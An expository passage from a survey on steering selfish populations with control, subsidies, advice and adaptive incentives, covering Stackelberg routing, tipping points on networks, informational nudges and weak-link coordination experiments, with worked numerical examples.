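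Suppose a leader directs a share α of the drivers, up to one half, and sends them all to the fixed road. The rest take the other road, and the average time is

α + (1 − α)² = 1 − α + α²

The average travel time falls from 1 hour with no control to 0.91 hours when the leader controls a tenth of the drivers (α = 0.1) and 0.75 hours when it controls half (α = 0.5). The controlled drivers still travel for an hour, while the others need only half an hour when α = 0.5. Nobody is worse off than before, but every controlled driver would gain by switching roads, so the leader has to keep controlling them.

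Small amounts of control don't always help. If the fixed road took 0.8 hours, 20% of selfish drivers would choose it anyway. A leader that sent 20% of the traffic there would change nothing, because the remaining drivers would all take the other road. The leader must control 60% of the traffic to reach the best outcome, an average travel time of 0.64 hours. *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games* (Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis, 2005) proves that control is useless whenever the leader puts no more traffic on any road than selfish drivers would have put there.

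They also give a method for finding the smallest share that achieves the optimum on any set of parallel roads:

1. Compute the best traffic level for each road and the level that selfish drivers would produce.
2. Use controlled traffic to fill every underused road to its best level.
3. Set those roads aside and repeat with the remaining roads and traffic.
4. Stop when selfish drivers produce the best pattern on the roads that are left.

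In their example with five links, the leader must control 60% of the traffic. It fills three links in the first pass and a fourth in the second, leaving the largest link to everyone else. The loads they report imply that controlling this much traffic cuts the average delay by only 7%, from about 6.8 to 6.3.

A leader with a smaller share has a harder problem. Roughgarden proved that finding its best strategy is NP-hard, even on parallel roads where delay rises linearly with traffic. A simpler strategy is to compute the best overall traffic pattern and fill the slowest roads in it first, since selfish drivers are least likely to use them. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) reports Roughgarden's bounds for this strategy on parallel roads. If the leader controls a share α of the traffic, total delay is at most 1/α times the optimum, however delay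 depends on traffic, and at most 4/(3 + α) times the optimum if delay is linear. A leader with half the traffic therefore keeps total delay within 2 times the optimum in general and 1.14 times in the linear case. With no control, the first factor has no limit and the second is 1.33.

### Why control can fail on larger networks

Bonifaci and colleagues prove that the general guarantee fails once roads can branch and rejoin. For any controlled share below 100%, they construct networks on which delays are many times the optimum whatever strategy the leader uses, and the ratio grows with the size of the network. For example, when drivers travel between many pairs of towns, those who remain selfish take routes that delay other people who would otherwise have had a clear road. The leader can't control all the traffic between every pair, so the damage grows with the number of pairs.

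These networks are built to be bad, and a leader can still expect a useful result on many others. With straight-line delays, it can use a rule called SCALE, which sends a share α of the optimal traffic along each route. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* gives the bound on total delay, relative to the optimum, as

(1 + √(1 − α))² / (2(1 + √(1 − α)) − 1)

This is 1.33 with no control and 1.21 when the leader controls half the traffic. SCALE is easy to apply but can waste control. On Pigou's roads, it sends half of the controlled drivers to the road that selfish drivers already prefer, so a leader who controls 50% of the traffic gets an average travel time of 0.81 hours instead of 0.75. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) extends the rule to roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars, where the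 leader directs only the self-driving cars.

For arbitrary delays, Bonifaci and colleagues give a strategy whose total delay is no more than the best possible delay with 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic. For example, a leader that controls 75% of drivers (α = 0.75) does at least as well as a perfect planner with 50% more drivers.

Their negative result also applies to unselfish drivers, because a leader could have directed them to make the same choices. Even if 99% of drivers cared only about the common good, the selfish 1% could cause unlimited losses on a large enough network. They also cite a result by Chen and Kempe that limits the loss on every network, under a mild condition on delays, if all drivers give at least some weight to other people's delays. On these networks, making every driver slightly less selfish can therefore reduce losses more than controlling almost all of them.

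### Committed minorities and tipping points

In the 101-person adoption game, 76 people must commit to adopting before the other 25 gain by following. If the 76 start together, they break even, because each has 75 other adopters.

A temporary subsidy of 1 lowers the tipping threshold to 25%, so 26 committed people are enough. A leader can therefore spend money to reduce the number of people it has to recruit.

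The best-known experiment on committed minorities, *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), also found a threshold of about 25%, though for a different reason. The researchers placed 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, members met in random pairs and each named a face in a picture, earning money if their names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a new one. The new name took over in the groups where confederates made up at least 25%, but not in those where they made up less.

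Both names were equally good, so a person who knew everyone's choices would switch only if more than half the group used the new one. But the players saw only their own partners' choices. If confederates make up a quarter of the group, a player who bases the choice on the last five meetings has about a 10% chance of having met mostly confederates. That player may switch, which makes others more likely to switch. With 25 remembered meetings, the chance is well under 1%, so it takes a larger minority to change the group's choice when players remember more meetings.

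The 25% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to other settings. The groups were small, nobody had a stake in the old name, and the researchers controlled the confederates, who had no reason to give up. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a case with more at stake. Participants' preferences gradually turned against an established norm, but anyone who left it early was penalized for not conforming. In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful, even when members set the penalty themselves. These results are better evidence for thresholds in general than for any particular number.

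### Who knows whom

So far, everyone has responded to the whole population. Suppose instead that each person responds only to their neighbours, so that x in the payoff 2x − 1.5 is the share of their neighbours who adopt. The same 101 people could form a ring, in which each person has two neighbours, or a star, in which one person is linked to the other 100, who have no other links.

| | Everyone linked | Ring | Star |
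|---|---|---|---|
| Committed people needed, no subsidy | 76 | 51 | 1 |
| Committed people needed, subsidy of 1 | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheapest targeted payments, nobody committed | 57 | 51 | 1.5 |

In the ring without a subsidy, a person adopts only if both neighbours do. Two uncommitted people side by side would each wait for the other, so the leader must recruit at least every second person. If its 51 recruits all stood together, nobody else would join. With a subsidy of 1, one adopting neighbour is enough, and adoption spreads around the ring from a single person. In the star, everyone else's only neighbour is the person in the centre, so the leader needs to recruit only that person.

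In *Controlling network coordination games*, Durand, Como and Fagnani (2019) study how to find the smallest group that must be controlled first, which they call an optimal control set. In their model, people copy the majority of their neighbours and choose at random when there is a tie. One committed person can then convert a whole ring of people without a subsidy, though adoption may advance and retreat many times before it reaches everyone. If 101 people are all linked to one another, 50 must be committed.

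Their search works backward from a population in which the leader controls everyone:

1. Pick a person at random.
2. If the leader still holds that person and at least half of their neighbours, release the person. They would join once those neighbours had adopted.
3. If the leader has already released that person but still holds at least half of their neighbours, take the person back with a small probability ε.
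4. Repeat, and keep the smallest group found.

Without the third step, the search can get stuck. In the star, the leader might release the centre first. It could then release nobody else, because each remaining person's only neighbour would already have been released, so it would still be controlling 100 people when one is enough. Taking back the centre lets it release the others. Durand and colleagues prove that, when ε is small, the search spends most of its time at the smallest control sets, but they don't guarantee that it finds one quickly.

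### Paying the right people

A leader that can't command anyone can pay selected people to go first. The last row of the table gives the total of the smallest rewards that would start and complete the spread, excluding tiny amounts to break ties. In the ring, the first person needs 1.5, the next 99 need 0.5 each, and the last needs nothing because both neighbours have already adopted. Paying everyone the same reward would still cost 151.50 in all three networks. The method resembles the unequal payments in one-shot games, except that these followers only have to react to what their neighbours have already done, not predict one another's choices.

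Riehl, Ramazi and Cao (2017), in *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks*, apply the idea to people who copy whichever neighbour earns the most. To convert an imitator, the leader may do best to pay a neighbour who has already adopted, rather than the imitator, so that adopting looks successful. The leader also needs at least one adopter at the start, because imitators only copy choices that someone is already making.

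Their method requires each person to earn more when neighbours make the same choice as they do. If the network starts at an equilibrium, rewards for adopting never cause anyone to stop adopting, and the network settles on the same final pattern whatever order people move in. The leader can therefore test a reward with one short simulation. To find the smallest uniform reward that works, the leader lists the payoff differences that could matter and runs a binary search over them.

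For targeted rewards, Riehl and colleagues' algorithm selects the payment at each step that would bring the most progress per unit of money, then lets the change spread through the network before selecting the next. In the star, paying the centre 1.5 converts everyone, while the same payment to anyone else converts only that person. In simulations, the algorithm came close to the cheapest solution and did better than several simpler rules, including choosing people by their number of connections or by their earnings.

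The original version measures progress partly with a potential function, a single quantity that rises whenever someone switches. Because such a function can be hard to find, *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) replaces it with a count of how many people adopt. This version works for networks that mix imitators with people who choose their best response, as long as people move toward a choice only when others have done so. In simulations, it performed about as well as the specialised algorithms. Both methods assume that the leader knows the network, everyone's payoffs and how people decide, which is a demanding assumption outside a simulation.

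### Raising the incentive until people move

A leader that knows much less can increase an incentive until the population responds. Zino, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *On Adaptive-Gain Control of Replicator Dynamics in Population Games*, propose a feedback rule of this kind. For the adoption game, the rule changes the incentive g at the rate

k(H − x)g

Here k sets the speed, x is current adoption, and H is a level, say 90%, that the leader is confident lies above the tipping threshold. The incentive grows while adoption is below H and shrinks once adoption is above it. Adopters get g whenever they meet a non-adopter, so each receives g(1 − x) on average.

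They prove that if people follow the replicator equation and at least a few have adopted, this rule leads everyone to adopt, and the incentive then fades to zero. The rule works for any positive k. The leader needs a safe estimate of the threshold, but doesn't need to know the payoffs. If the leader set H at 60%, the incentive would begin to shrink before people had a reason to continue without it.

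The guarantee doesn't limit the cost, and a small initial incentive can be expensive. Suppose k = 1, H is 90% and adoption starts at 10%. If g starts at 0.1, adoption drops to about 0.6% before the incentive is large enough to reverse the decline. The incentive keeps growing while adoption recovers, and the payment peaks at almost 6 per adopter. Adoption passes 75% after about 5.6 units of time. If g starts at 1.5, adoption never falls, the payment stays below 3, and adoption passes 75% in less than half the time.

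The leader can instead pay adopters for meeting each other, which gives each an average of gx. Zino and colleagues call this a conformity incentive, and the payment for meeting non-adopters an innovation incentive. A city that wanted people to leave their cars at home could reward innovation with a discount for each person who cycles or takes the bus, or conformity with a cheaper joint ticket for people travelling together.

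A conformity incentive must also grow fast enough when adoption is close to zero. At that point, adopters lose about 1.5 and their share x shrinks at about that rate. The payment gx can offset the loss only if g grows faster than x shrinks, so g's growth rate must exceed 1.5. In simulations, the conformity incentive moved the population faster but reached a higher peak. Zino and colleagues suggest starting with an innovation incentive and switching to a conformity incentive when the population is closer to the target.

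Only the conformity incentive can hold everyone at a target that is unstable without an incentive, such as universal silence in the prisoner's dilemma. An innovation incentive pays nothing once there is no one left to convert, which is when people would be tempted to leave. It can still hold a population at a mix of strategies. For example, with the scores used earlier for the two suspects, confessing is worth 1.5 more on average than keeping silent when half of a large population confesses. The feedback rule would settle at a payment of 1.5 to each person who keeps silent, without the leader having to calculate that amount.

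### Changing how people see the risk

A leader could also try to make some people more willing to risk adopting early. Andreoni and colleagues found that the people who started a change in their experiment tended to be more tolerant of risk. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) work out how many people's attitudes to risk would have to change, and by how much. They mainly have in mind autonomous agents, whose attitudes to risk can be set by their designers.

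In their example, two agents who meet get 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent that goes by average payoffs chooses A only when more than two-thirds of the population does. Each agent values an uncertain payoff Z at

(1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]

where E is the average over possible outcomes. A positive β makes the agent risk-seeking. With β = 2, an even chance of 0 or 4 is worth about 3.65 to it instead of 2, and it chooses A as soon as about 2% of the population does.

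Agents revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make mistakes. Mohammadi and colleagues study which state the population spends almost all its time in as mistakes become very rare. Without intervention, everyone chooses B in that state. If the leader sets β = 2 for 34 of 100 agents, everyone chooses A instead.

The 34 risk-seekers are far fewer than two-thirds of the agents because the other switches needed are expected to happen by mistake. Once the risk-seekers choose A, another 33 agents must choose it by mistake before the remaining agents want to follow. To leave the state where everyone chooses A, 34 agents must choose B by mistake, which is slightly less likely than 33 choosing A by mistake. In a large population with an ordinary tipping threshold of τ, the share of changed agents must exceed 2τ − 1. For the adoption game, that is 50%.

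Making a smaller group even more risk-seeking doesn't help, and neither does changing everyone slightly if each agent would still wait for half the population to choose A first. Changing too few agents can lower the average payoff. In the example, if the leader changes between about 4% and 33% of the agents, the changed agents choose A, the others choose B, and they often fail to match. The average falls below the original 2, reaching about 1.92 when a sixth of the agents have changed. Adding new risk-seeking agents takes more of them than changing existing ones (51 instead of 34), because the newcomers also enlarge the population that has to settle on A.

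The main weakness of the result is that Mohammadi and colleagues give no guarantee of how long the population will take to move. If agents err 1% of the time, the chance that 33 of the 66 unchanged agents err at the same moment is less than 1 in 10⁴⁷. To move the population within any realistic period, a leader would have to get close to the ordinary threshold of two-thirds, by changing more agents or by paying some of the others to switch.

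## Can advice and information replace payments?

In the adoption game, a public recommendation to adopt is enough, without any payment from the leader, if each person thinks any other person is more than 75% likely to follow it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, advice to keep silent fails however much each suspect trusts the other to follow it. If a suspect thinks the other will keep silent with probability q, confessing is better by 2 − q. This advantage falls from 2 as trust grows, but it is still 1 when trust is complete. Advice can help a leader reach targets that require followers to randomise, as in the coin-tossing example, but it can't keep informed followers at an outcome that each would gain by leaving.

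### Campaigns that only some people follow

A leader can't expect everybody to take its advice. Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, ask what a campaign can achieve if only some people follow it, and only for a while. Their model has four steps:

1. The leader recommends an action to each person.
2. Each person independently accepts the advice with probability α. Those who accept, the recruits, switch to the recommended action.
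3. Everyone else settles into an equilibrium, taking the recruits' actions as given. If there are several such equilibria, the leader plans for the worst.
4. The recruits stop following the advice. People then switch to their best responses, one at a time, until no one can gain by switching.

Unlike a committed minority, the recruits end up acting in their own interest. In the 101-person adoption game, the leader needs 76 recruits. Its chance of getting them is about 90% if α is 80%, but about 15% if α is 70%. If it gets enough recruits, everyone keeps adopting after the campaign ends, but otherwise everyone may go back to not adopting.

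Other games need far fewer recruits. Suppose 100 commuters can each drive at a cost of 1 or share a bus that costs 20 in total. Everyone driving is an equilibrium, because a lone passenger would pay the full 20. If 20 people try the bus, the next passenger would pay 20/21, which is less than the cost of driving, so everyone else joins and the total cost falls from 100 to 20. A campaign with 10 recruits would fail, because the next passenger would pay 1.82. But 10 recruits are too few only if the bus costs at least 11, so when a campaign of that size fails, there was less to gain, because everyone driving costs at most about nine times as much as the bus.

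Balcan and colleagues prove a general version for games in which people split the cost of the routes they use. With n people, the expected final cost is at most a constant times (log n)/α times the lowest possible cost. Without a campaign, it can be n times the lowest. The factor 1/α arises because the recruits already share the cost of the recommended routes, which gives everyone else a fairly cheap option. The factor log n comes from the last step, when people may drift away from those routes. Even the best equilibrium can cost about log n times the optimum, so the bound grows only by the factor 1/α when some people ignore the advice.

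When people want to match their neighbours on a network, the result changes sharply at α = 50%. Above that share, everyone almost certainly ends up with the recommended choice if each person has enough neighbours. Below it, a campaign may achieve nothing. Suppose a network has a red group and a blue group with few links between them, and the leader recommends red. If 40% of the blue group try red, the others still have mostly blue neighbours, so they stay blue and the recruits switch back. If a network is made up of small separate groups, a campaign can fall short at any α below 100%, because some groups will contain no recruits.

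In some games, two people who ignore the advice can spoil the result. Suppose each of n jobs runs almost instantly on its own machine but takes an hour on any other, and each job's owner has to wait for everything on the machine to finish. If two jobs are on each other's machines, neither owner gains by moving, because they would still have to wait an hour for the other's job. The whole schedule then takes an hour, even if everyone else follows the advice.

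*Circumventing the Price of Anarchy* (Balcan, Blum and Mansour, 2013) also considers people who test the advice before deciding whether to follow it. In each round of a trial period, they either follow the advice or play their best response, and then they commit to one or the other based on experience. The leader can still bring costs close to the optimum in cost-sharing games, and the advice now works for people who want to match their neighbours even if they have few of them. The paper also shows that information matters in cost-sharing games, because people who react only to the costs they observe can't, in general, reach a low-cost outcome in a reasonable number of steps.

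In *Constant Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games via Public Service Advertising*, Demaine and Zadimoghaddam extend the approach to players who build a network together. *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011) shows that recruiting a small constant share of agents is enough in covering games, where agents decide how much to contribute to shared requirements.

### When information is not enough

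Yorulmaz and colleagues study a game in which two players decide each round whether to invest, without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. A leader that knows the conditions sends a public signal according to a rule it announced in advance. The leader wants both players to invest in every round.

Suppose conditions are good half the time. A player who doesn't invest earns 0, and one who invests alone earns 1. If both invest, each earns 2 in good conditions and loses 3 in bad ones, so if both always invest, each loses an average of 0.5 per round. Signals can't change this average, so investing together must lose money on average after at least one signal. Players who learn without regret won't keep investing together after that signal.

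The leader can still use information to get both players to invest in most rounds. Suppose it sends an "invest" signal in every good round and in just under two-thirds of the bad ones. Investing after that signal is then slightly profitable on average, even if the other player invests too. Both players learn to invest when they see the signal, so they invest together in about 83% of rounds.

Payments that shrink to zero on average can't achieve the rest. When both players invest, each takes a loss and would gain by staying out, so the leader must keep paying in those rounds to offset the loss. A promise to pay a player who invests alone would cost nothing once both invest, but it wouldn't reduce that loss.

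Constant payments do work: if the leader pays enough to make investing worthwhile even in bad conditions, as Yorulmaz and colleagues propose, the share of rounds in which the players deviate shrinks to zero. In this example, that takes more than 3 per player per round. (Their condition is missing a minus sign, but the proof shows that the payment must exceed the loss in bad conditions.)

This example needs much less than 3. Players who don't know the conditions care only about their average payoff, so a leader that gives no information can pay each of them just over 0.5 per round. If it instead sends the "invest" signal in some rounds and pays only in the others, it must pay 3 in about a sixth of the rounds, which also averages 0.5. Information doesn't reduce the average payment needed to get both players to invest every time, but it lets the leader accept investment in 83% of rounds and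 pay nothing.

Yorulmaz and colleagues use information to speed up learning. They add a round of signalling before the repeated game so that the players start closer to the target. If this raises the probability that a player initially makes the right choice from 50% to 90%, the paper's bound on deviations, at 95% confidence, falls by about 28%. The leader must still pay the same amount per round.

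### Forecasts that people learn to trust

Shakarami, Cherukuri and Monshizadeh (2020), in *Steering the aggregative behavior of noncooperative agents*, consider a regulator that can't set a price but can publish a forecast of it. Each follower acts on an expected price of

λ = γp + (1 − γ)g

Here p is the forecast, g is the follower's own guess, and γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the follower's trust in the regulator. After acting, the follower learns the real price, and trust rises if the forecast was close enough and falls otherwise.

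Suppose each household uses 10 − λ units of electricity when it expects a price of λ, and the real price stays within 0.2 of 4. Households that expect a price of 4 use 6 units. If they tolerate forecast errors of up to 0.5, the regulator can publish any forecast between 3.7 and 4.3 without losing their trust. It can therefore raise or lower each household's use by up to 5%, to between 5.7 and 6.3 units. If it forecast a price of 6 to cut use to 4 units, households would stop trusting it and go back to their own guesses.

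Shakarami and colleagues propose two ways to choose the forecast. In one, called a hard nudge, the regulator raises the forecast when total use is above the target and lowers it when use is below, always keeping it within the safe range. If the target is 5.8 units per household, the forecast settles at 4.2, every household comes to trust it fully in finite time, and use converges to 5.8. If the target is 5, use stops at 5.7, the nearest level the regulator can reach.

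A soft nudge allows the forecast to start or move outside the safe range, but pulls it back more strongly the further out it is. If this pull is strong enough, use converges to the same target. Neither method requires the regulator to know the households' preferences, but the regulator does need a safe estimate of how much error they tolerate. The more cautious the estimate, the less the regulator can change their behaviour.

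The regulator succeeds by misleading people. In the example, it keeps forecasting a price of 4.2 even though the price averages 4. The households in the model judge a forecast by the size of its error and ignore the direction. Households that kept a record would notice that the forecast was usually too high and could subtract 0.2, and the nudge would stop working.

Shakarami and colleagues call the method a nudge because it leaves people free to choose and doesn't directly change their incentives. They note that informational nudges may use "possibly misleading" information. The direct harm here is small, since using 5.8 units instead of 6 leaves a household only 0.02 worse off. But people who discovered the bias might also ignore the regulator's honest warnings. A leader in the adoption game doesn't have to mislead anyone, because a forecast that everyone will adopt comes true if people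 believe it.

### Beliefs about how others would react

In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025), a coordinator tells each player how the others would respond to that player's choices. In one example, two players share a resource. If 12 units are available, a player who takes x earns ln x plus the logarithm of what is left after both have taken their shares. In equilibrium each takes 4, although both would be better off if each took 3.

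The coordinator tells each player that the other will always take the same amount. Each then expects that taking x will leave 12 − 2x, so taking 3 seems best. Each sees the other take 3, as the coordinator predicted. But a player who took 4.5 would see the other still take 3, and would earn more. The false belief therefore keeps them at the better outcome only until one of them tries a different amount.

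Morri and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs exist in a wide range of games, but acknowledge that players may not trust what a coordinator tells them. In an alternative version, the coordinator gives each player only a target payoff, and the players work out their own beliefs about the others.

### Choosing whom to inform

Even free messages use up people's attention. In the model of Raineri and colleagues, each person has an opinion and an action. People want to act as others do, agree with others' opinions and behave consistently with their own. The leader sends its message to selected people, who then hear it instead of other people's opinions. This gives the leader a great deal of influence in the model, but few real broadcasters can replace everything a person hears from friends.

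The leader first searches for a small group of people whose targeting is enough to make the whole population switch. At regular intervals, it then looks for someone it can stop targeting. It drops a person only if it is sure that nobody who has switched will switch back and that everyone else will still switch. It has to keep targeting people for a while after everyone has switched, because opinions change more slowly than behaviour and people might otherwise switch back.

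Raineri and colleagues simulated this on the social network of 84 people in a Malawian village. Dropping people along the way cut the total effort by up to half without delaying the change. The savings were smaller on artificial networks of 200 people, at 4% to 7% when links were random and 6%, 11% and 26% in three tests on more structured networks.

### Laboratory evidence on bonuses and messages

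Economists study bad coordination with the weak-link game, in which a group's result depends on whoever makes the least effort. In Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, groups of four "employees" each choose an effort E of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earn

200 − 5E + B × (lowest effort in the group)

where B is a bonus rate. With a bonus rate of 6, each employee earns 240 if all choose 40, and 200 if all choose 0. Both outcomes are equilibria. An employee who goes from 0 to 10 gains 10 if all the others do the same but loses 50 if even one doesn't.

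The table shows how likely each colleague must be to make the same move before the move is worth the risk, assuming colleagues decide independently. This experiment included only the groups of four.

| Bonus rate | Group of 2 | Group of 4 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 63% | 85% | 97% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% | 95% |
| 14 | 36% | 71% | 93% |

Brandts and Cooper ran six treatments with about ten groups in each. All the groups first played ten rounds at a bonus rate of 6, and in most of them the lowest effort fell to zero. The rate then rose to 8, 10 or 14, except in a control treatment where it stayed at 6 for another ten rounds. Raising the bonus improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Restarting the game without raising the bonus didn't help.

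Based on the table, a larger bonus should work better. Brandts and Cooper explain the result by arguing that an increase mainly signals that it is time for everyone to try again. When the bonus later fell, groups that had improved mostly kept up their effort. This supports the idea that a temporary payment can produce a lasting change when the target is already an equilibrium.

If a bonus works mainly as a signal, messages might work as well and cost less. Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, tested this with 86 groups of four employees. After ten rounds, the lowest effort was zero in 77 of the groups. In most groups, a participant then became manager for up to 20 rounds and chose the bonus rate. Some managers could also send written messages, and in one treatment the employees could reply.

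Average bonuses were similar across treatments, but effort and profits were higher when managers could send messages, and higher still when employees could reply. The most effective kinds of message raised profits by more than 30% on average, while raising the bonus reduced them slightly. Successful managers asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would benefit, and told employees that they were well paid. The claim about pay worked even if it wasn't true. Employees helped most by advising the manager on what to tell the others.

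The evidence that messages help is stronger than the evidence about which messages work best. The experimenters chose which managers could communicate but not what they wrote, so those who wrote good messages may have been better managers in other ways. The effect of messages also depended on who wrote them. Managers in Barcelona did worse than those in Cleveland, mainly in the treatments with communication. Across all treatments, 22 groups never got their lowest effort above zero after the first ten rounds.

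Bonuses looked more useful in the earlier experiment, probably because employees could see everyone's effort, so one person could set an example for the rest. In the later experiment, employees saw only the lowest effort, so nobody could tell if a colleague was trying harder. Brandts and Cooper chose this design partly to make the manager's leadership matter more. A leader whose followers can't observe one another therefore has more reason to rely on messages.

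Messages also work less well among strangers. In another weak-link experiment, groups with fixed members recovered after receiving a credible recommendation to aim for the best outcome. When the members changed from round to round, groups recovered only if they also received performance bonuses.

Group size also matters, as the table implies. Brandts and Cooper report that in an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, the lowest effort in each of the seven groups of 14 to 16 people was the minimum possible by the tenth round, while pairs almost always reached the highest level. *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer, Rottenstreich and Knez, 2001) tested whether a leader could overcome the effect of group size. A randomly chosen member of each group urged the others to choose the efficient action. Small groups generally succeeded and large ones failed, but participants tended to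 credit or blame the leader rather than group size.

In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Weber started with small groups that coordinated well and gradually added people who knew the group's history. Some of these groups still coordinated well once they were large, whereas groups that started large had failed to.

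## What must the leader know, and can followers mislead it?

A leader that knows the followers' payoffs and learning rules can work out in advance what incentives to offer, but few real leaders know either. They can instead start with a guess and adjust the incentives as they see what followers do, which engineers call adaptive incentive design. Followers who understand how the leader adjusts the incentives may be able to exploit it.

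### Slow prices and fast followers

Some leaders can measure the harm each agent does to others without knowing what the agent privately wants. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, propose a scheme for them that runs at two speeds. In each round:

- The agents move part of the way toward a new choice, such as their best response: x becomes (1 − γ)x + γf(x, p).
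- The leader moves each agent's price part of the way toward the harm that agent causes: p becomes (1 − β)p + βe(x).

The harm from agent i, eᵢ(x), is the increase in social cost when i does slightly more, minus the increase in i's own cost. In the toll game, this equals average use. Suppose β is 0.1 and there is no toll at first, so average use is 1.5. The leader raises the toll to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The users' best response is now 3 − 0.15 − 1.5 = 1.35. If they move halfway toward it, average use falls to 1.425, and the next toll is 0.2775. After 20 updates the toll is 0.96, close to the best toll of 1.

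If the process stops, the agents are in equilibrium and each pays a Pigouvian toll, so the outcome is the social optimum, provided social cost is strictly convex.

The process converges under three conditions. First, β must eventually become tiny compared with γ, so that agents see almost constant prices. Both must also shrink at suitable rates, such as 1/k for β and k^(−0.6) for γ in round k. Second, the agents must reach equilibrium from any starting point if the leader holds prices fixed. Third, the slow movement of prices must be stable. Maheshwari and colleagues give conditions under which this holds for firms choosing how much to produce, for traffic routing and for some games on networks.

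The second condition is more restrictive than the paper suggests. Strict convexity of each agent's cost in its own choice does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, although Maheshwari and colleagues state that it does. For example, if two agents choose numbers between −1 and 1 and each minimises ½xᵢ² − 2x₁x₂, there are three equilibria, in which both choose −1, both choose 0 or both choose 1. The adoption game also fails the condition.

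As with Sandholm's prices, a leader whose goal is total welfare doesn't need to know agents' private benefits. A leader with a different goal, such as cutting pollution, must also know how much each agent's own cost would change if the agent slightly changed its current choice.

### Prices that respond only to the leader's own goal

*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) removes that requirement. The leader raises an agent's price if social cost would fall when the agent does less, and lowers it if social cost would fall when the agent does more. The change in price is proportional to the slope of social cost with respect to the agent's action. Computing a hypergradient, the slope of the leader's cost with respect to its incentives, normally requires knowing how the equilibrium will shift. This method uses neither that shift nor the agents' costs.

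Take the toll game with equal groups of light and heavy users, and suppose the leader wants both to use 1 unit. It can measure social cost by the squared distance from that target. After each round, it then adds each group's excess use to that group's toll:

| Update | Light toll | Heavy toll | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
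| 3 | 0.375 | 1.375 | 1.0625 | 1.0625 |

The tolls approach 0.5 and 1.5, the values the leader would have calculated if it had known both groups' preferences. The light users' toll starts to rise after the first update, because the heavy users' toll has reduced congestion and drawn light users onto the road.

The method works because use tends to fall when prices rise. When the leader changes several prices, the sum of each price change times the resulting change in use is negative, so the leader's cost keeps falling. This requires the followers' game to be strongly monotone, which again excludes the adoption game. Social cost must also be strongly convex, with its minimum inside the range of possible choices.

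Vasileiou and colleagues prove convergence both for a leader that sees the agents' equilibrium at each price and for one that sees the agents only while they are still adjusting. In the second case, the leader must already know a safe region of prices that contains the right one, and it skips any update that would leave this region. The region depends on the agents' private costs, so the leader must start with some knowledge of them, which the researchers call "a necessary compromise".

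### Learning preferences while steering

A leader can also estimate what agents want and use the estimates to set incentives. Suppose a user who faces a toll τ chooses an amount of use x, at a cost of ½ax² − bx + τx that doesn't depend on what others do. The leader doesn't know a or b, but it knows the user will choose x so that ax = b − τ. If use is 3 without a toll and 2 with a toll of 1, then a must be 1 and b must be 3, so a toll of 2 will bring use down to 1. If the leader always charged the same toll, it couldn't work out both a and b. It must sometimes try other tolls, and each trial moves behaviour away from the target.

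Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, balance these aims by switching between random incentives, which reveal followers' preferences, and the incentives that look best so far. They define regret as the squared distance from the target, summed over rounds. After t rounds, regret is at most proportional to t^γ log t, where the leader can set γ as low as 2/3. With γ = 2/3, the bound on average regret per round after a million rounds is a fifth of the bound after 1,000.

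The method assumes that agents don't affect one another, respond immediately, and have costs that follow a polynomial of known degree. It also assumes that the random error is in the leader's record of the incentive and is independent of the agent's behaviour. Many real errors would not meet these conditions, and the paper leaves other kinds of error for later work.

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that affect one another through a shared environment, such as countries that pollute the same air. The leader announces payments for a whole season, observes noisy records of what happened, and updates its estimates before the next season. It adds random variation to the payments, which it reduces over time. Average regret then shrinks to zero, and so does the leader's average net spending, because charges to some agents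 eventually cover payments to others. These results require that the leader know how the environment responds to actions, and that the agents have quadratic costs and play a Nash equilibrium in every season.

### When the leader doesn't know how followers learn

The same payment may move quick learners past a tipping threshold but leave slow ones short of it. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader that knows the game and has a list of possible learning rules, one of which the followers actually use. The followers are Markovian, meaning their next strategy depends only on their current one and the rewards on offer. This assumption suits people who rely on recent experience, but no-regret learners usually need to take account of their whole history.

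The leader gets only one attempt, because it can't ask a real population to start again. It can, however, simulate each rule on its list beforehand. It looks for the plan with the highest average, across the list, of

β × (value of the final outcome) − (total payments)

The steering gap is the difference between the value of the final outcome and the best possible value. With a larger β, the leader pays more to reduce this gap. Huang and colleagues prove that if some plan can make the gap small enough under every rule on the list, the plan chosen with a large enough β also leaves only a small gap under each rule. No other plan can reduce the cost or the gap under one rule without increasing one of them under another.

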